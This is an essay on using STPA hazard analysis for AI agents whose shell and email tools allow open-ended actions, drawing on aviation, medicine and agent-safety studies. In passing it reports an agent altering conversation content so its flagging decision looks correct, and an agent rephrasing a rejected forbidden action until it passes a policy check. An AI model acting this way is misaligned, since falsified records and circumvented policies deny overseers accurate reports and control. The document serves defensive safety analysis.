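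The study's worked example is an agent that reads chat groups for an intelligence agency and flags conversations in which someone is planning a bombing. Barrett and colleagues give one UCA for each type, all of them belonging to the human controller:

- The controller fails to take an inadequate agent out of operation or to modify it.
- The controller updates the agent unnecessarily.
- The controller acts too late.
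- The controller believes the agent is safe after taking it out of operation, and puts it back into use.

The last entry gives the controller's belief instead of the actual condition, a mistake that Leveson and Thomas warn against. A corrected entry would be "Returns the agent to service while it still misses bomb threats".

The agent's own job is to flag conversations. An analyst could have listed that action as easily as "open the doors", with a UCA such as "does not flag a conversation in which someone is planning a bombing". But in one of the study's loss scenarios, the agent alters the content of a conversation so that its decision appears correct. Altering conversations was not one of the few actions the agent was supposed to have, and no row for "flag a conversation" would have led an analyst to it.

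*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) gives an AI agent its own control actions and words them, like the other actions in the analysis, as requests and commands between named parts of the system.

### Agents with a fixed job

Two further analyses from 2026 show what makes an agent's list easier to write. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) studies an agent that lets one person supervise a swarm of drones guarding a base. The operator specifies an intent, the agent works through a tool server, and mission commands lead to commands that move the drones. One of the UCAs reads "Drone does not issue alert when unidentified individual is present". It includes a real condition, but it lists the drone as the source of the action instead of the agent that directs it.

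The exercise also tested how much of such a system an outsider can work out. One team knew the design, while another had incomplete knowledge and had to reason from what a patrol needs, such as planning the mission, avoiding obstacles and recognizing things to report. All five responsibilities that the second team identified existed in the actual system. A patrol's responsibilities, and the commands that follow from them, are predictable because its purpose is stable. They are also predictable for the calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues studied, but not for the maintenance agent.

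In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to the class of tools that use language models to write hazard analyses, including their own. One of the controllers is the language model, which could in principle write any text, but its control actions are named after the types of document it produces. They are to generate losses, hazards, UCAs and constraints. Other actions in the structure include distributing a report and overriding the gate that blocks faulty reports. Some of the resulting entries have clear contexts, such as emailing a report while validation errors remain unresolved.

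Naming actions by document type works here because ordinary code determines when the model runs and where its text goes. The names don't indicate whether the text is any good, so the tool runs eight automatic checks for problems such as vague language and unverified safety standards. These can catch a constraint like "the system should be safe", but they would miss a hazard that is well worded but wrong.

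In tests with models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 UCAs per system, compared with 22 for the coding agent. These counts are a poor measure of coverage, because dividing the same actions more finely produces more entries, and the list still omits any action that nobody named.

### Did the method need adapting?

Carlucci and colleagues report that their methods "required little adaptation" and that they could apply the default version of STPA. Rismani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the UCA step. Barrett and colleagues likewise advise people who analyze specific applications to use the regular method. Sean Fillingham is an author of both the December 2025 study and the coding-agent analysis, so the three judgements are not fully independent.

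The coding agent's table supports the claim for the human controllers. All 16 of their entries include a condition beginning with "when", "before" or "after", such as killing an instance "before it is clear model is unresponsive". A few of these conditions still leave a difficult judgment to the controllers. For example, the oversight team errs if it does not kill an instance that is producing dangerous output. This is a proper context because it describes the state of what the team controls, but the table doesn't help the team recognize dangerous output.

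Four of the agent's six entries have at least the form of a context. The other two are both in the "provided" column, one for each of the agent's open-ended actions.

Filling in a table is also weak evidence that a method has worked. In March 2025, the standards body SAE International published a standard that sets out what an analysis must include to count as compliant STPA. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit, against this standard, of a government project on an important information system unrelated to AI agents. The project's team used STPA's terms but had not carried out most of the required activities, and 57 of the 70 items scored zero. The audit is a reason to judge an analysis by its entries rather than its vocabulary, although the coding-agent analysis was done much more carefully, with every step documented and every UCA linked to hazards.

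Carlucci and colleagues can reasonably defend the agent's two rows against criticism. They describe the work as exploratory, keep it deliberately abstract, and state that it covers only some of the UCAs a full application would produce. They are mainly interested in the people and organizations around the agent. Elsewhere in the paper, they apply a related method to published governance documents and list 15 controllers, which do not include the coding agent. The STPA table served this purpose well. The UCA in which the oversight team kills an instance too late led to the useful finding that delays in monitoring and approval can make a correct shutdown command ineffective.

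Carlucci and colleagues expect that a fuller list would require more detailed knowledge of a real company's control structure. The lack of that knowledge explains most of what is missing, but only part of the problem with shell commands. Knowing the control structure would help where the company keeps a list of commands the agent may run without approval, because an analyst could examine them one at a time. It would not supply a context for "execute shell commands" as a whole, since the danger can lie in the text of the command.

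Carlucci and colleagues did have to adapt the third method in the paper, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. It examines how ordinary variation in linked activities can combine to cause harm, and it assumes that technology's performance varies little. They had to override this assumption because AI agents behave too variably. STPA has no matching assumption. An analyst can enter any named command in the left-hand column, including one that stands for every program the agent could write.

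## How has STPA handled human operators, who can also act in countless ways?

Analysts have applied STPA to pilots, nurses and managers for years, although nobody could list everything these people might do. A pilot, for example, can say anything over the radio, pull any circuit breaker or walk out of the cockpit. Analysts keep their lists short by including only the commands that belong to a person's job.

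### Commands that belong to a role

The handbook's example is an aircraft's wheel brakes. A computer called the brake system control unit (BSCU) brakes automatically on landing or after a rejected takeoff (Autobrake) and pulses the brakes when the wheels skid (anti-skid).

Leveson and Thomas begin with the flight crew's responsibilities. The crew decides when the aircraft needs braking, chooses between automatic and manual braking, sets up the BSCU, and watches for malfunctions. Besides the manual braking command, the crew therefore needs to be able to arm the BSCU and choose its settings, and to turn it off if it malfunctions. The UCAs for turning it off are:

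| Type | When is "power off the BSCU" unsafe? |
| --- | --- |
| Not provided | The braking system behaves abnormally, and the crew leaves the BSCU on. |
| Provided | The braking system is working normally, and the aircraft needs anti-skid. |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The crew turns the BSCU off before Autobrake or anti-skid has finished, while the aircraft still needs it. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable, because the command has no duration. |

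If the BSCU stays off too long, the problem appears in the "power on" row, as a command that comes late or never.

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA handles people just as it handles any other part of a system, and this table supports this. An analyst would write the same entries for a program that operated the same switch, because each context is a state of the brakes or the aircraft and doesn't depend on what the crew is thinking.

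The crew could also cut the BSCU's power by pulling a circuit breaker. That action has no row of its own and doesn't need one. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to name a command by its function, "BSCU power on/off", instead of by the button that sends it, so pulling the breaker is another way of giving a command already on the list.

The list also stays short because the aircraft responds only to the controls its designers installed. A simplified diagram in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions* (Thomas, 2018) shows five kinds of command that a crew can give to the autopilot and flight director, such as switching the autopilot on and setting its targets. It also shows six other things the crew can move directly, such as the flaps and the landing gear. The maintenance agent's shell has no comparable set of controls.

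### When the command is as broad as "provide treatment"

Some human roles have commands nearly as broad as "run a shell command". Harrington's (2025) MIT master's thesis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, gives a physician the single control action "provide treatment". The physician's UCAs include treating a patient who does not need treatment, treating a condition the patient does not have, treating too late, and stopping before the treatment has dealt with the condition.

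These entries rely heavily on the word "need", much as the coding agent's entry relied on "scope". They are more useful, though, because medicine has independent ways to establish need. A second physician can examine the patient, order a test or consult a guideline, and will often reach the same answer. There may be no such guideline for an arbitrary script on a company's server.

The physician's table still misses some unsafe actions. Harrington describes a 2017 death in a Tennessee hospital, where a nurse meant to give a claustrophobic patient the sedative Versed before a scan but instead gave vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles. None of the physician's entries quite fits the nurse's action, because the patient did need a sedative and the nurse did not misjudge the condition or the timing. The action was unsafe because the nurse picked the wrong drug, and "provide treatment" leaves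 out the choice of drug, just as "run a shell command" leaves out the text of the command.

An analyst can fix this by splitting "provide treatment" into narrower commands, such as giving a particular drug at a particular dose. This is a lot of work but feasible, because a hospital stocks a limited number of drugs and its dispensing cabinet can record each one a nurse takes out.

### What the human-factors extensions add

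Leveson and Thomas's handbook offers little guidance on modelling human perception and action, as Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021) point out in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*. Several researchers have tried to provide more, but their work mostly concerns the fourth step, in which analysts ask why a UCA would occur, and does not change the list of commands.

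*Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Thornberry, 2014) added two categories of cause, for a total of five. One is that a person fails to detect feedback or misinterprets it. The other, "inappropriate affordance of action", concerns the actions that a person's surroundings make possible. Thornberry used these categories to rework an earlier analysis of an air traffic procedure and found new instances of UCAs as well as new causes. By searching for causes more effectively, an analyst can therefore find UCAs to add to those identified in the third step.

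France (2017), in *Engineering for humans*, developed a method that has become popular. The analyst asks how the operator chose the action, what the operator believed about the system, and how the operator formed those beliefs. France tested the method on an automated parking system at several levels of automation.

In Thomas's account of this method, the analyst identifies the UCAs before considering anything specific to humans. One UCA is that the driver does not brake when the car is parking itself and the computer fails to react to an obstacle. The analyst then lists the driver's relevant beliefs about matters such as whether the system is on and whether an obstacle is in the car's path, and asks how each belief could be wrong. For example, the driver may think that the computer has seen the obstacle and will brake. In a related case, the driver doesn't steer because they don't realize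 that they switched the system off when they briefly grabbed the wheel earlier.

This kind of analysis is valuable when an ordinary command seems right to the person giving it. In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) applied the method to how pilots control pitch during a stall, using scenarios from the loss of Air France flight 447. Any list of a pilot's commands would include raising the nose, but it is harder to explain why a trained pilot would do so in a stall.

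Harrington extended France's work from operators to managers and regulators, and provided templates that help analysts without human-factors training find scenarios. In the Tennessee case, relevant conditions included a severe staff shortage and the nurse's assignment as a "floater" who helped in different parts of the hospital. Harrington states that the first three steps of STPA "remain largely unchanged" for systems that include people.

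Analysts sometimes list an action that no designer intended as a command. In one of Thomas's examples, a car's electronic gear selector gave drivers poor feedback about which gear they had chosen. The UCA is "Driver exits vehicle when vehicle is not in park". Getting out of the car is not a command to the gearbox, and the accompanying diagram has no arrow for it. An analyst could fit the entry within the listed commands by rewriting it as an omission, in which the driver does not select Park before getting out.

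Phillips and colleagues studied a Dutch port where truck drivers often ignored signs that diverted them from a closed terminal to a holding area. The port couldn't force drivers to comply because of the road layout. After studying port documents and interviewing two of the port's managers, the analysts produced 92 UCAs and more than 400 scenarios. In one UCA, a driver uses social media to tell other drivers to head for the closed terminal. The analysts included this action, though no port would assign it to drivers, because they had asked how drivers actually influence the traffic.

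They then tried a different model of human behaviour, which starts from what a person wants to achieve and what the surroundings make possible. With it, they identified more things that drivers might do, such as driving up to the terminal to see whether it was closed, or persuading its managers to let them in first. Asking about goals can therefore lengthen the list of actions as well as the list of causes. This approach worked here because the drivers' main goal, delivering a container on time, was easy to identify and stayed the same from day to day.

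### How air traffic control limits what people say

Air traffic controllers work by talking, and speech is as open-ended as program text. Aviation deals with this through standard phraseology, a set of prescribed wordings for routine instructions. A controller who wants an aircraft to climb gives its call sign and says "climb to flight level 350" (about 35,000 feet). The pilot then reads back the safety-critical parts of the instruction, and the controller corrects any mistakes they hear.

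This lets an analyst treat a sentence as a command with a few settings. The aircraft can be wrong, and the altitude can be too high or too low, so the analyst can ask STPA's usual questions.

*Assuring Safety of NextGen Procedures* (Fleming, Leveson and Placke, 2013) analyzes a procedure that lets an aircraft over the ocean climb or descend through another aircraft's altitude with less separation than usual. In its control structure, the arrow from the air traffic controller to the crew carries flight instructions and the clearance for this manoeuvre. The controller's UCAs in the full analysis concern only two commands. The controller can approve the manoeuvre when the aircraft do not meet the criteria, for the wrong aircraft, or too early or too late. The controller can also fail to order the crew to break off the manoeuvre, or order it unnecessarily or too late.

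The flight crew also has two commands, to carry out the manoeuvre and to break it off. Even with this short list, Fleming and colleagues identified 19 safety requirements that were missing from the two official documents they compared their analysis with. For example, the official analysis assumed the other aircraft would keep to its flight plan, although an emergency could force it to change course.

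The analysts consider the wording of messages when they look for causes. For example, people may confuse old and new communication protocols, or misspeak. Standard phraseology reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. When no standard phrase fits, pilots and controllers use plain language, and the analyst no longer has the short list of settings.

Some of the rules exist because of accidents. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM crew began their takeoff without clearance and radioed that they were "at takeoff", which the controller took to mean they were waiting in position. The aircraft hit another jumbo jet on the runway, and 583 people died. Controllers now say "take-off" only when they give or cancel a takeoff clearance, and otherwise use words such as "departure".

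### People who act outside their role

Analysts who list only a role's commands will miss some of what people in that role do. In 1994 a captain on Aeroflot flight 593 let his teenage son sit at the controls. The boy unintentionally disconnected part of the autopilot, the crew failed to recover the aircraft, and all 75 people on board died. A table of flight-crew commands would include turning the aircraft and disconnecting the autopilot, but probably not letting a child sit in the captain's seat.

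Improvisation can also save lives. When United Airlines flight 232 lost all its hydraulic systems in 1989, the crew could no longer move the surfaces that steer the aircraft, so they steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived the crash landing. Far fewer would probably have lived if the airline had allowed the crew to use the throttles only for their listed purpose.

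STPA allows for some departures of this kind. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from obedience. Air traffic control has authority over pilots, who generally have to follow its instructions but can disobey when the safety of the flight requires it. The analyst therefore cannot assume that following a command is always safe.

On both flights, the people in the cockpit acted on the aircraft through controls that an analyst could have listed. Nobody had foreseen who would use them or why, but the aircraft could only turn, climb or change speed. The truck drivers are more like an AI agent, because roads and phones let them do many things that the port never planned for.

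### Which of these limits does an AI agent have?

A short list of a person's commands is useful only if harmful actions outside it are rare. Roles, training, licences, a slow pace of work and shared norms help make such actions rare among pilots and nurses. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) compares the management of human error with the problems of agents built on generative AI. It is a short position paper that argues mainly from analogies and examples, so it is better at identifying differences than at measuring them.

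They take twelve well-known causes of human error and describe an equivalent of each for agents. Fatigue corresponds to a task that requires more context than the agent can process, and distraction to material in the context that leads the agent to neglect its policies. Like the extensions for human operators, this comparison helps an analyst explain why an agent might do something unsafe. It does little to help the analyst identify which unsafe things the agent might do.

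Training and licensing carry over to AI agents only in part. A pilot's licence is informative because someone who flew well in last month's test will probably fly much the same way today. Bellay and colleagues argue that generative models lack this stability, since a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. The maintenance agent might handle a hundred full disks correctly and then treat the next one differently because of an odd file name. Developers can test a model before release, and further training does improve its behaviour, but a good test result is weaker evidence about untested situations than it would be for a pilot.

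The pace of work makes a large difference even if an agent is as careful as a person. Suppose one in every 100,000 commands is harmful in a way that no analyst has listed. A technician who enters 200 commands a day would enter one such command every 500 working days on average, or about every two years. A thousand agents that each run 500 commands a day would together run five a day. A colleague may also notice a technician's mistake before the next step, but an agent may finish the whole task in that time.

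Agents do have some shared norms, because their models learn from text that people wrote. The maintenance agent probably doesn't need a rule against deleting every backup to make room for new ones. But Bellay and colleagues point out that norms implicit in a model can conflict with the policies of the organization using it. For example, deleting old files is good practice on most computers, but it could be illegal at a company that has to keep its records for ten years. They also describe how an agent may correctly reject a forbidden action, then rephrase essentially the same action several times until it gets around the policy.

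A fixed role is easier for a company to provide. Bellay and colleagues distinguish between a "person approach", which tries to correct the individual, and a "system approach", which also changes the surroundings so that inevitable errors do less harm. For agents, they recommend defining the agent's role in the larger system, structuring its inputs and outputs to fit that role, and using restricted languages that something outside the agent can check. Such a language would do for an agent roughly what standard phraseology does for an air traffic controller. A job description alone would not sufficiently constrain the maintenance agent, because its shell would still accept any text.

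## Can open-ended actions be sorted into a short list of classes?

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to start with broad actions, such as an aircraft's climb manoeuvre, and later refine them into pitch, thrust and other commands. They suggest this even when the details are already known, because analysing broad actions gives quicker results and reveals the wider problems first.

An analyst could treat an AI agent the same way, grouping its possible actions into a few classes and giving each class a row in the table. However, a climb consists of a few known commands, so the analyst can always finish refining it later, while a class such as "delete data" can't be broken down into a finite list of commands and may have to stay in the final table as it is. How useful the table is then depends on how the analyst defines the classes.

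### Tools, capabilities and effects

The simplest scheme has one class for each tool. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) comes close, with a flat list of 15 permissions such as `slack_read`, `slack_write` and `http_request`. The list separates reading from writing wherever the security implications differ, since reading mainly risks a leak, while writing can leave something harmful behind or let the agent impersonate someone. The permission a call needs is easy to identify, but one of the 15, `code_execute`, would cover everything the maintenance agent can do with its shell.

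A second scheme groups actions by capability. Doshi and colleagues want every tool to carry a capability label, such as read-only, write-only, read-write or execute, along with labels for the confidentiality of data and the trustworthiness of the tool's output. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, sorts them into perception, reasoning and action tools. These labels let an analyst compare an email tool with a database tool, but the broadest cover very different actions. "Execute" includes every program, and a tool that controls a computer's mouse is an action tool whatever it clicks on.

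The third scheme groups actions by their effect on the world. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) has seven classes: reading, adding, modifying, destroying, small payments, large payments and commitments to outside parties. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has twelve, graded by their consequences and by how hard they are to undo. They range from reading to creating further agents, and include drafting documents for a person, filing reports with a regulator and changing permissions. Drafting a report is fully reversible, while filing the same text has legal effect.

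Effect classes also work when the agent's tools overlap. The maintenance agent can delete a table through the shell or the query tool, but both actions count as deletions, so a single constraint covers them.

A list of verbs can still miss important differences between actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) therefore records the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and whether the action affects other people, money or the physical world. Its example is an agent that reads a bank record. Verbs alone would put this in the same class as reading a weather forecast.

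Effect classes are harder to apply than classes based on tools. Anyone can see which tool an agent is calling, but putting the call in an effect class requires predicting what it will do. For arbitrary programs, Rice's theorem rules out a method that always predicts this correctly.

### The labels that tools already carry

The Model Context Protocol includes a small classification scheme that is already in use. A server, which is a program that offers tools to agents, can attach four annotations to each tool. The protocol's schema defines them as follows:

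| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value assumed if missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment. | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, as opposed to only adding things. | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same settings has no further effect. | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does. | True |

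The defaults are deliberately pessimistic, so a tool without annotations counts as destructive. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the annotations in the July 2026 revision.

The server's developer can supply annotations but doesn't have to. The client, which is the software on the agent's side, must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how anyone could use an annotation they couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

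A label can also be wrong without anyone being dishonest. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines tools whose descriptions don't match their code, and advises developers not to trust tool descriptions by default. Doshi and colleagues think that a company can probably trust the labels on tools it built itself, but that an open market would need something more, such as certification.

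Many tools have no useful label. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted the annotations on 98,291 tools from servers they could reach through the protocol's official registry. They found none on 26 percent of the tools. A single publisher supplied 45 percent of the tools and filled in all four annotations on every one. When that publisher is excluded, the share with no annotations rises to 47 percent. The label that says whether a tool is destructive has no meaning on a read-only tool. Only 12.9 percent of all tools had a destructive-or-not label that applied to them, and 3.1 percent were marked as destructive.

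Even complete and accurate annotations would help little with the maintenance agent, because they describe a tool and not a particular call. Its shell would have the same labels whether the agent ran `df -h` or a command that erases the database. A non-destructive command can also be unsafe. For example, a command that writes an enormous log file only adds data, but it could stop the database if the disk is nearly full.

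### Two tests for a set of classes

A set of classes can replace a list of commands only if it covers every action the agent can take. In a given context, all the actions in a class must also be equally safe or unsafe, so that one entry in the table applies to all of them.

Program analysis has a standard way to handle classes that fail the second test. Suppose a variable x is always either −2 or 2. An error checker usually can't track every possible value of every variable, so it might record only that x lies between −2 and 2. If the program later divides 10 by x, the checker has to warn about division by zero because its range includes zero, even though x is never zero. But if the checker gives no warning, no number in the range causes the error, so no actual value of x does either. This is called a sound abstraction, which can raise false alarms but never misses a real error of the kind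 the checker looks for.

The same reasoning applies to a class of actions. If its members differ, the analyst has to judge the class by its worst member, so providing the class is unsafe in a context if any member is unsafe there. Judging the maintenance agent's shell commands by the typical one would be a serious mistake, because most are harmless. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a worst-member rule to whole tools. It counts a tool as destructive if even one possible call to it could permanently erase or replace data, transfer money, send a message or execute whatever command the caller supplies.

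The class "run a shell command" works poorly under this rule because at least one possible command is harmful in every state of the server. The class is therefore unsafe to provide in every row of the context table. When the disk is about to fill, withholding the class is also unsafe, so Thomas's check for conflicts would report that no controller can be safe, as it would for a fire on a moving train.

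The train's conflict is real because the same action, opening the doors, is dangerous both to take and to leave out. The server's conflict arises because the analyst put two different commands in one class, one that erases the database and must not run, and one that empties a temporary folder and must run. This kind of conflict is a sign that a class is too coarse.

The words "in a given context" in the second test also matter, because knowing an action's class is often not enough to judge it. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of an operator who types "set machine speed to 100 RPM". The machine has a light curtain, a safety sensor that detects when something interrupts a beam, and the command is acceptable only if the curtain is clear. A checker that sees only the text gets the same input whether the curtain is clear or blocked,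 so if it always gives the same answer to the same text, it must be wrong in one of the two cases. Random guessing does no better, because on average it is also right in only one of the two.

Taukoor and colleagues tested four language models on 15 such pairs of cases. With only the command text, no model could reliably tell the two cases apart. One approved every command and another rejected every command. When the models were also given the safety rules and the state of the machine, the best got both answers right in 13 pairs and the worst in none. The models were small and the test was short, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But the argument about missing information applies however capable the model is.

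### Effect classes for the maintenance agent

An analyst can find better classes for the maintenance agent by starting from the hazards, as Thomas did to find the variables for the train door. Customer records can be lost (M-1) if the agent deletes or overwrites data. Customers can lose access to the database (M-2) if the agent stops a service or uses up a resource such as disk space. Unauthorised people can read the records (M-3) if the agent sends data outside the company or changes permissions.

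Published taxonomies are useful for checking such a list, but they don't replace this step. *Insuring Every Action*, for example, has no separate class for stopping a service, which is probably the most direct route to M-2. It does have two classes for payments, which lead to none of the three hazards. The maintenance agent's table doesn't need those classes unless the company counts wasted money as a loss.

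Here is a UCA table for three of the classes:

| Effect class | Not provided | Provided | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete or overwrite data | The disk is about to fill, and the agent deletes nothing (M-2). | The data include customer records that have no intact copy elsewhere (M-1). The database needs the files in order to run (M-2). | The agent deletes old records before their backup has finished (M-1). The agent frees space only after the disk has filled (M-2). | A nightly deletion continues after staff begin to keep the only copy of some customer records in the folder (M-1). |
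| Send data outside the company | No hazard, if the company keeps its backups in-house. | The data include customer records, and the recipient has no authorisation to read them (M-3). | The agent sends a log to a supplier before removing the customer records from it (M-3). | A regular data feed continues after the recipient's authorisation has ended (M-3). |
| Change permissions | An employee has left, and the agent does not close an account that can read customer records (M-3). | The account that gains access belongs to someone without authorisation (M-3). The account that loses access is the one the database runs under (M-2). | The agent cancels the website's old database password before the website has the new one (M-2). | A contractor's temporary access remains after the work is finished (M-3). |

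In the earlier table, the command's name didn't state an effect, so the analyst had to describe the effect in the context. Here the class name states the effect, so the context in the "provided" column can specify the data, recipient or account that makes the action unsafe. Somebody can check most of these facts before the agent acts, for example by looking up the recipient in a list of authorised people.

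These contexts also bring the classes much closer to passing the second test. "Delete data" mixes safe and unsafe actions if the context is only "the server holds live data". But if the data include customer records with no intact copy elsewhere, every deletion of those data is unsafe, whichever tool or command the agent uses.

The "not provided" column needs more care, because a broad class makes a duty too weak. If the analyst inverts the first entry into "the agent must delete data when the disk is about to fill", the agent could comply by deleting the wrong data or one tiny file. The duty should name the result needed, such as a certain amount of free space.

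A class for starting another agent would be harder to write, because the new agent may be able to delete data, send it outside and change permissions. The same is true of scheduling a script. Unless something limits the new agent or the script, the analyst has to treat starting it as unsafe whenever any action it could take would be unsafe.

### Anything else

The three classes in the table still don't cover everything, even if we add stopping services, using up resources and starting agents. The agent could change the server's clock, or do something no analyst has thought of. The list needs an "anything else" class to pass the coverage test.

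Any list with a residual class passes the coverage test, even one with only "delete data" and "anything else." The second test is harder to pass, because in any given context the analyst can't rule out that the residual class has a harmful member. Under the worst-member rule, the class counts as unsafe in every context, even though it probably includes thousands of harmless commands. Whether to block these actions or ask a person about them is a question about the agent's interface.

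*CARE* (2026) describes a checker that is less strict with unknown actions. It sorts shell commands, mostly by their first word, into nine risk classes with weights from 0 to 1. Commands it doesn't recognize go into a class called UNKNOWN, with a weight of 0.35, while programs that fetch files over a network, such as `curl`, get 0.40. An unfamiliar program is therefore rated slightly less risky than a familiar downloader. A hazard analysis needs to consider the worst unfamiliar program, though the weight may be fair for the average one, since most do no harm. The protocol's rule for tools without annotations is closer to this worst-case approach.

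### Splitting a class, and when to stop

When a class mixes safe and unsafe actions, the analyst can split it, judge the parts separately, and split any part that is still mixed again. *CARE* includes several such splits. It lists `find` among the read-only commands because people mostly use it to search for files. But `find` can also run another program on the files it finds, so a further rule checks for that option.

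For the maintenance agent, an analyst might first divide deletions into those inside the temporary folder and those elsewhere. The first group still contains both safe and unsafe deletions, because some programs follow links that lead out of the folder, as happened with the Windows junctions. The analyst can split it again by whether the deletion follows links. Deleting files inside the temporary folder without following links is safe as long as nobody keeps anything important there. That condition belongs in the context, and the company can also make it a rule for its staff.

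Adding a variable to the context has the same effect as splitting the class. For example, the analyst could keep a single class of deletions and record in the context whether the files are in the temporary folder. The list of classes stays short, but the context table gets longer.

Some effects also have a size, so the analyst can again use STPA's checks for "too much" and "too little", which didn't work on program text. *Insuring Every Action* puts a $5,000 refund and a $50,000 refund in the same class of large payments but assigns each a different reserve. An analyst could split payments at whatever amount the company can afford to lose, but size is still a poor guide to harm for deletions.

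The analyst rarely needs to keep splitting until the members of every class are equally safe in every context, which for programs could go on forever. If the agent never needs any member of a class, the company can forbid the whole class, even if some of its members are harmless. The maintenance agent has no reason to spend money, so the company can forbid all payments without working out which would be safe. The analyst only has to separate the actions the agent needs from the dangerous ones, and can leave the rest in one large class.

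A split is also useless if nobody can apply it. Dividing deletions into "delete files that someone still needs" and "delete files that nobody needs" would pass the second test perfectly, but it only restates the hazard. When only splits like this one remain, further splitting won't help, and protection has to come from elsewhere, such as a backup that the agent can't change or delete.

### How reliably can anyone assign an action to its class?

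Even a well-designed set of classes fails if actions are put in the wrong ones. Simple rules based on words misclassify many actions. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that looked for destructive tools by their verbs, annotations, descriptions and confirmation code. In 40 repositories where they listed every tool, the program missed 83 percent of the destructive ones.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) reports its own errors in unusual detail. The researchers ran software over 66,192 skills, which are packages of instructions for agents, and sorted the shell commands in them into classes by their consequences. In one case the software found a destructive command in text that an agent was only writing to a file. It also treated code in other languages as shell commands, because labels such as "python" and "git" are also the names of commands. Correcting this removed 110,319 blocks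 of code from the analysis. A table that the researchers had written by hand included only 15 of the 33 labels, so the counts left out every action that deleted or transferred a code repository. Because of this omission, the scheme failed the coverage test even though it had a class for these actions.

Language models can do better because they can consider what a command does. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), a model estimates the probability that each of several factual statements is true of a proposed tool call. Its instructions are to examine every part of the command and not to rely on isolated keywords. Under these instructions, a destructive operation still counts as destructive even if the user has permitted it, which keeps classifying an action separate from deciding whether to allow it.

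The model evaluates each statement independently, so an action can belong to more than one class. For example, a command that copies a folder to an outside server and then deletes the original counts as both sending data outside and deleting data, so the analyst has to check it against both rows of the table.

Yao and colleagues also measured how well models classify whole tools. Two models from different developers used source code to classify 366 tools as destructive or not, and their labels matched for 89 percent of the tools. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' labels. They were sure about 56, and their joint judgement matched the models' final label for 51 of those. The other five were labelled destructive by the models, but the people considered their actions reversible or harmless.

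These errors are the right kind for a hazard analysis, but a sample of 56 could easily miss a small rate of more dangerous ones. The task was also easier than judging an agent's commands as it issues them. The models could read the tool's code, and they only had to decide whether some call to it could be destructive, not whether a particular call was.

Too many false alarms cause problems. Yao and colleagues paired the sampled tools with 25 open-source applications that run agents, and calculated what would happen if every application asked a person before using any tool not annotated as safe. The share of pairs in which a destructive tool could run without human approval would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 percent. In the remaining 5.4 percent, the destructive tools are annotated as read-only or non-destructive, so a cautious default for unlabelled tools would not stop them. But among tools that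 only looked destructive, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a question would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. People who see that many unnecessary questions may start to approve them without reading.

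## Can the agent's interface be narrowed until its actions can be listed?

A company can also narrow the agent's interface so that fewer actions are possible and an analyst can name each one. Unlike sorting commands into classes, this reduces what the agent can do. These limits, called interface constraints, determine which actions can affect the outside world and what those actions can contain. Software outside the agent enforces them.

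Suppose the company replaces the maintenance agent's shell with three tools, one to report disk usage, one to compress logs older than a chosen number of days, and one to empty a specific temporary folder. The UCA table then works almost as well as it did for the train door. Emptying the folder is unsafe while it holds the only copy of some customer records (M-1) or while the database is using files in it (M-2), and someone can check both conditions. Because the number of days is a quantity, the analyst can also ask what happens if it is too low. The drawback is that if the disk is still nearly full after the agent has used all three tools, the agent can only ask an engineer for help.

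### A calendar agent with three tools

Doshi and colleagues analyze a calendar agent with a narrow interface. After each calendar edit, it can list all events with their details, update an event, and send an email to any address. They prefer an agent to fixed rules here because a scheduling conflict often has no single solution, and the agent may need to negotiate by email.

In their example, a user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m. and the user agrees, but the notice it emails to colleagues reveals the appointment. No attacker is involved, and the agent is supposed to make every one of these tool calls. Limiting the agent to three tools therefore does not make it safe, because the email tool still accepts any text.

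To find rules that would prevent this, Doshi and colleagues start from the people the agent affects, ask what each of them values, and invert those values into losses. They then consider what behaviour could cause each loss, write a requirement against it, and turn the requirement into a rule that software can check. They arrive at two rules:

| | Privacy | Timely notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | The agent leaks the user's private information. | Attendees learn of a change too late. |
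| Requirement | Notices contain only essential event details, and nothing private unless the user authorises it. | The agent promptly tells all other attendees about every change. |
| Checkable rule | Event details, and anything derived from them, are private to people who do not attend the event. No email may contain data private to its recipient. | One email to every attendee directly follows each update. |

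They don't fill in STPA's four columns, but the privacy rule easily becomes an entry: "The agent sends an email that includes details of an event the recipient does not attend." This entry includes the kind of context that "run a shell command" lacked. It also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what is sensitive, because the calendar records who attends each event.

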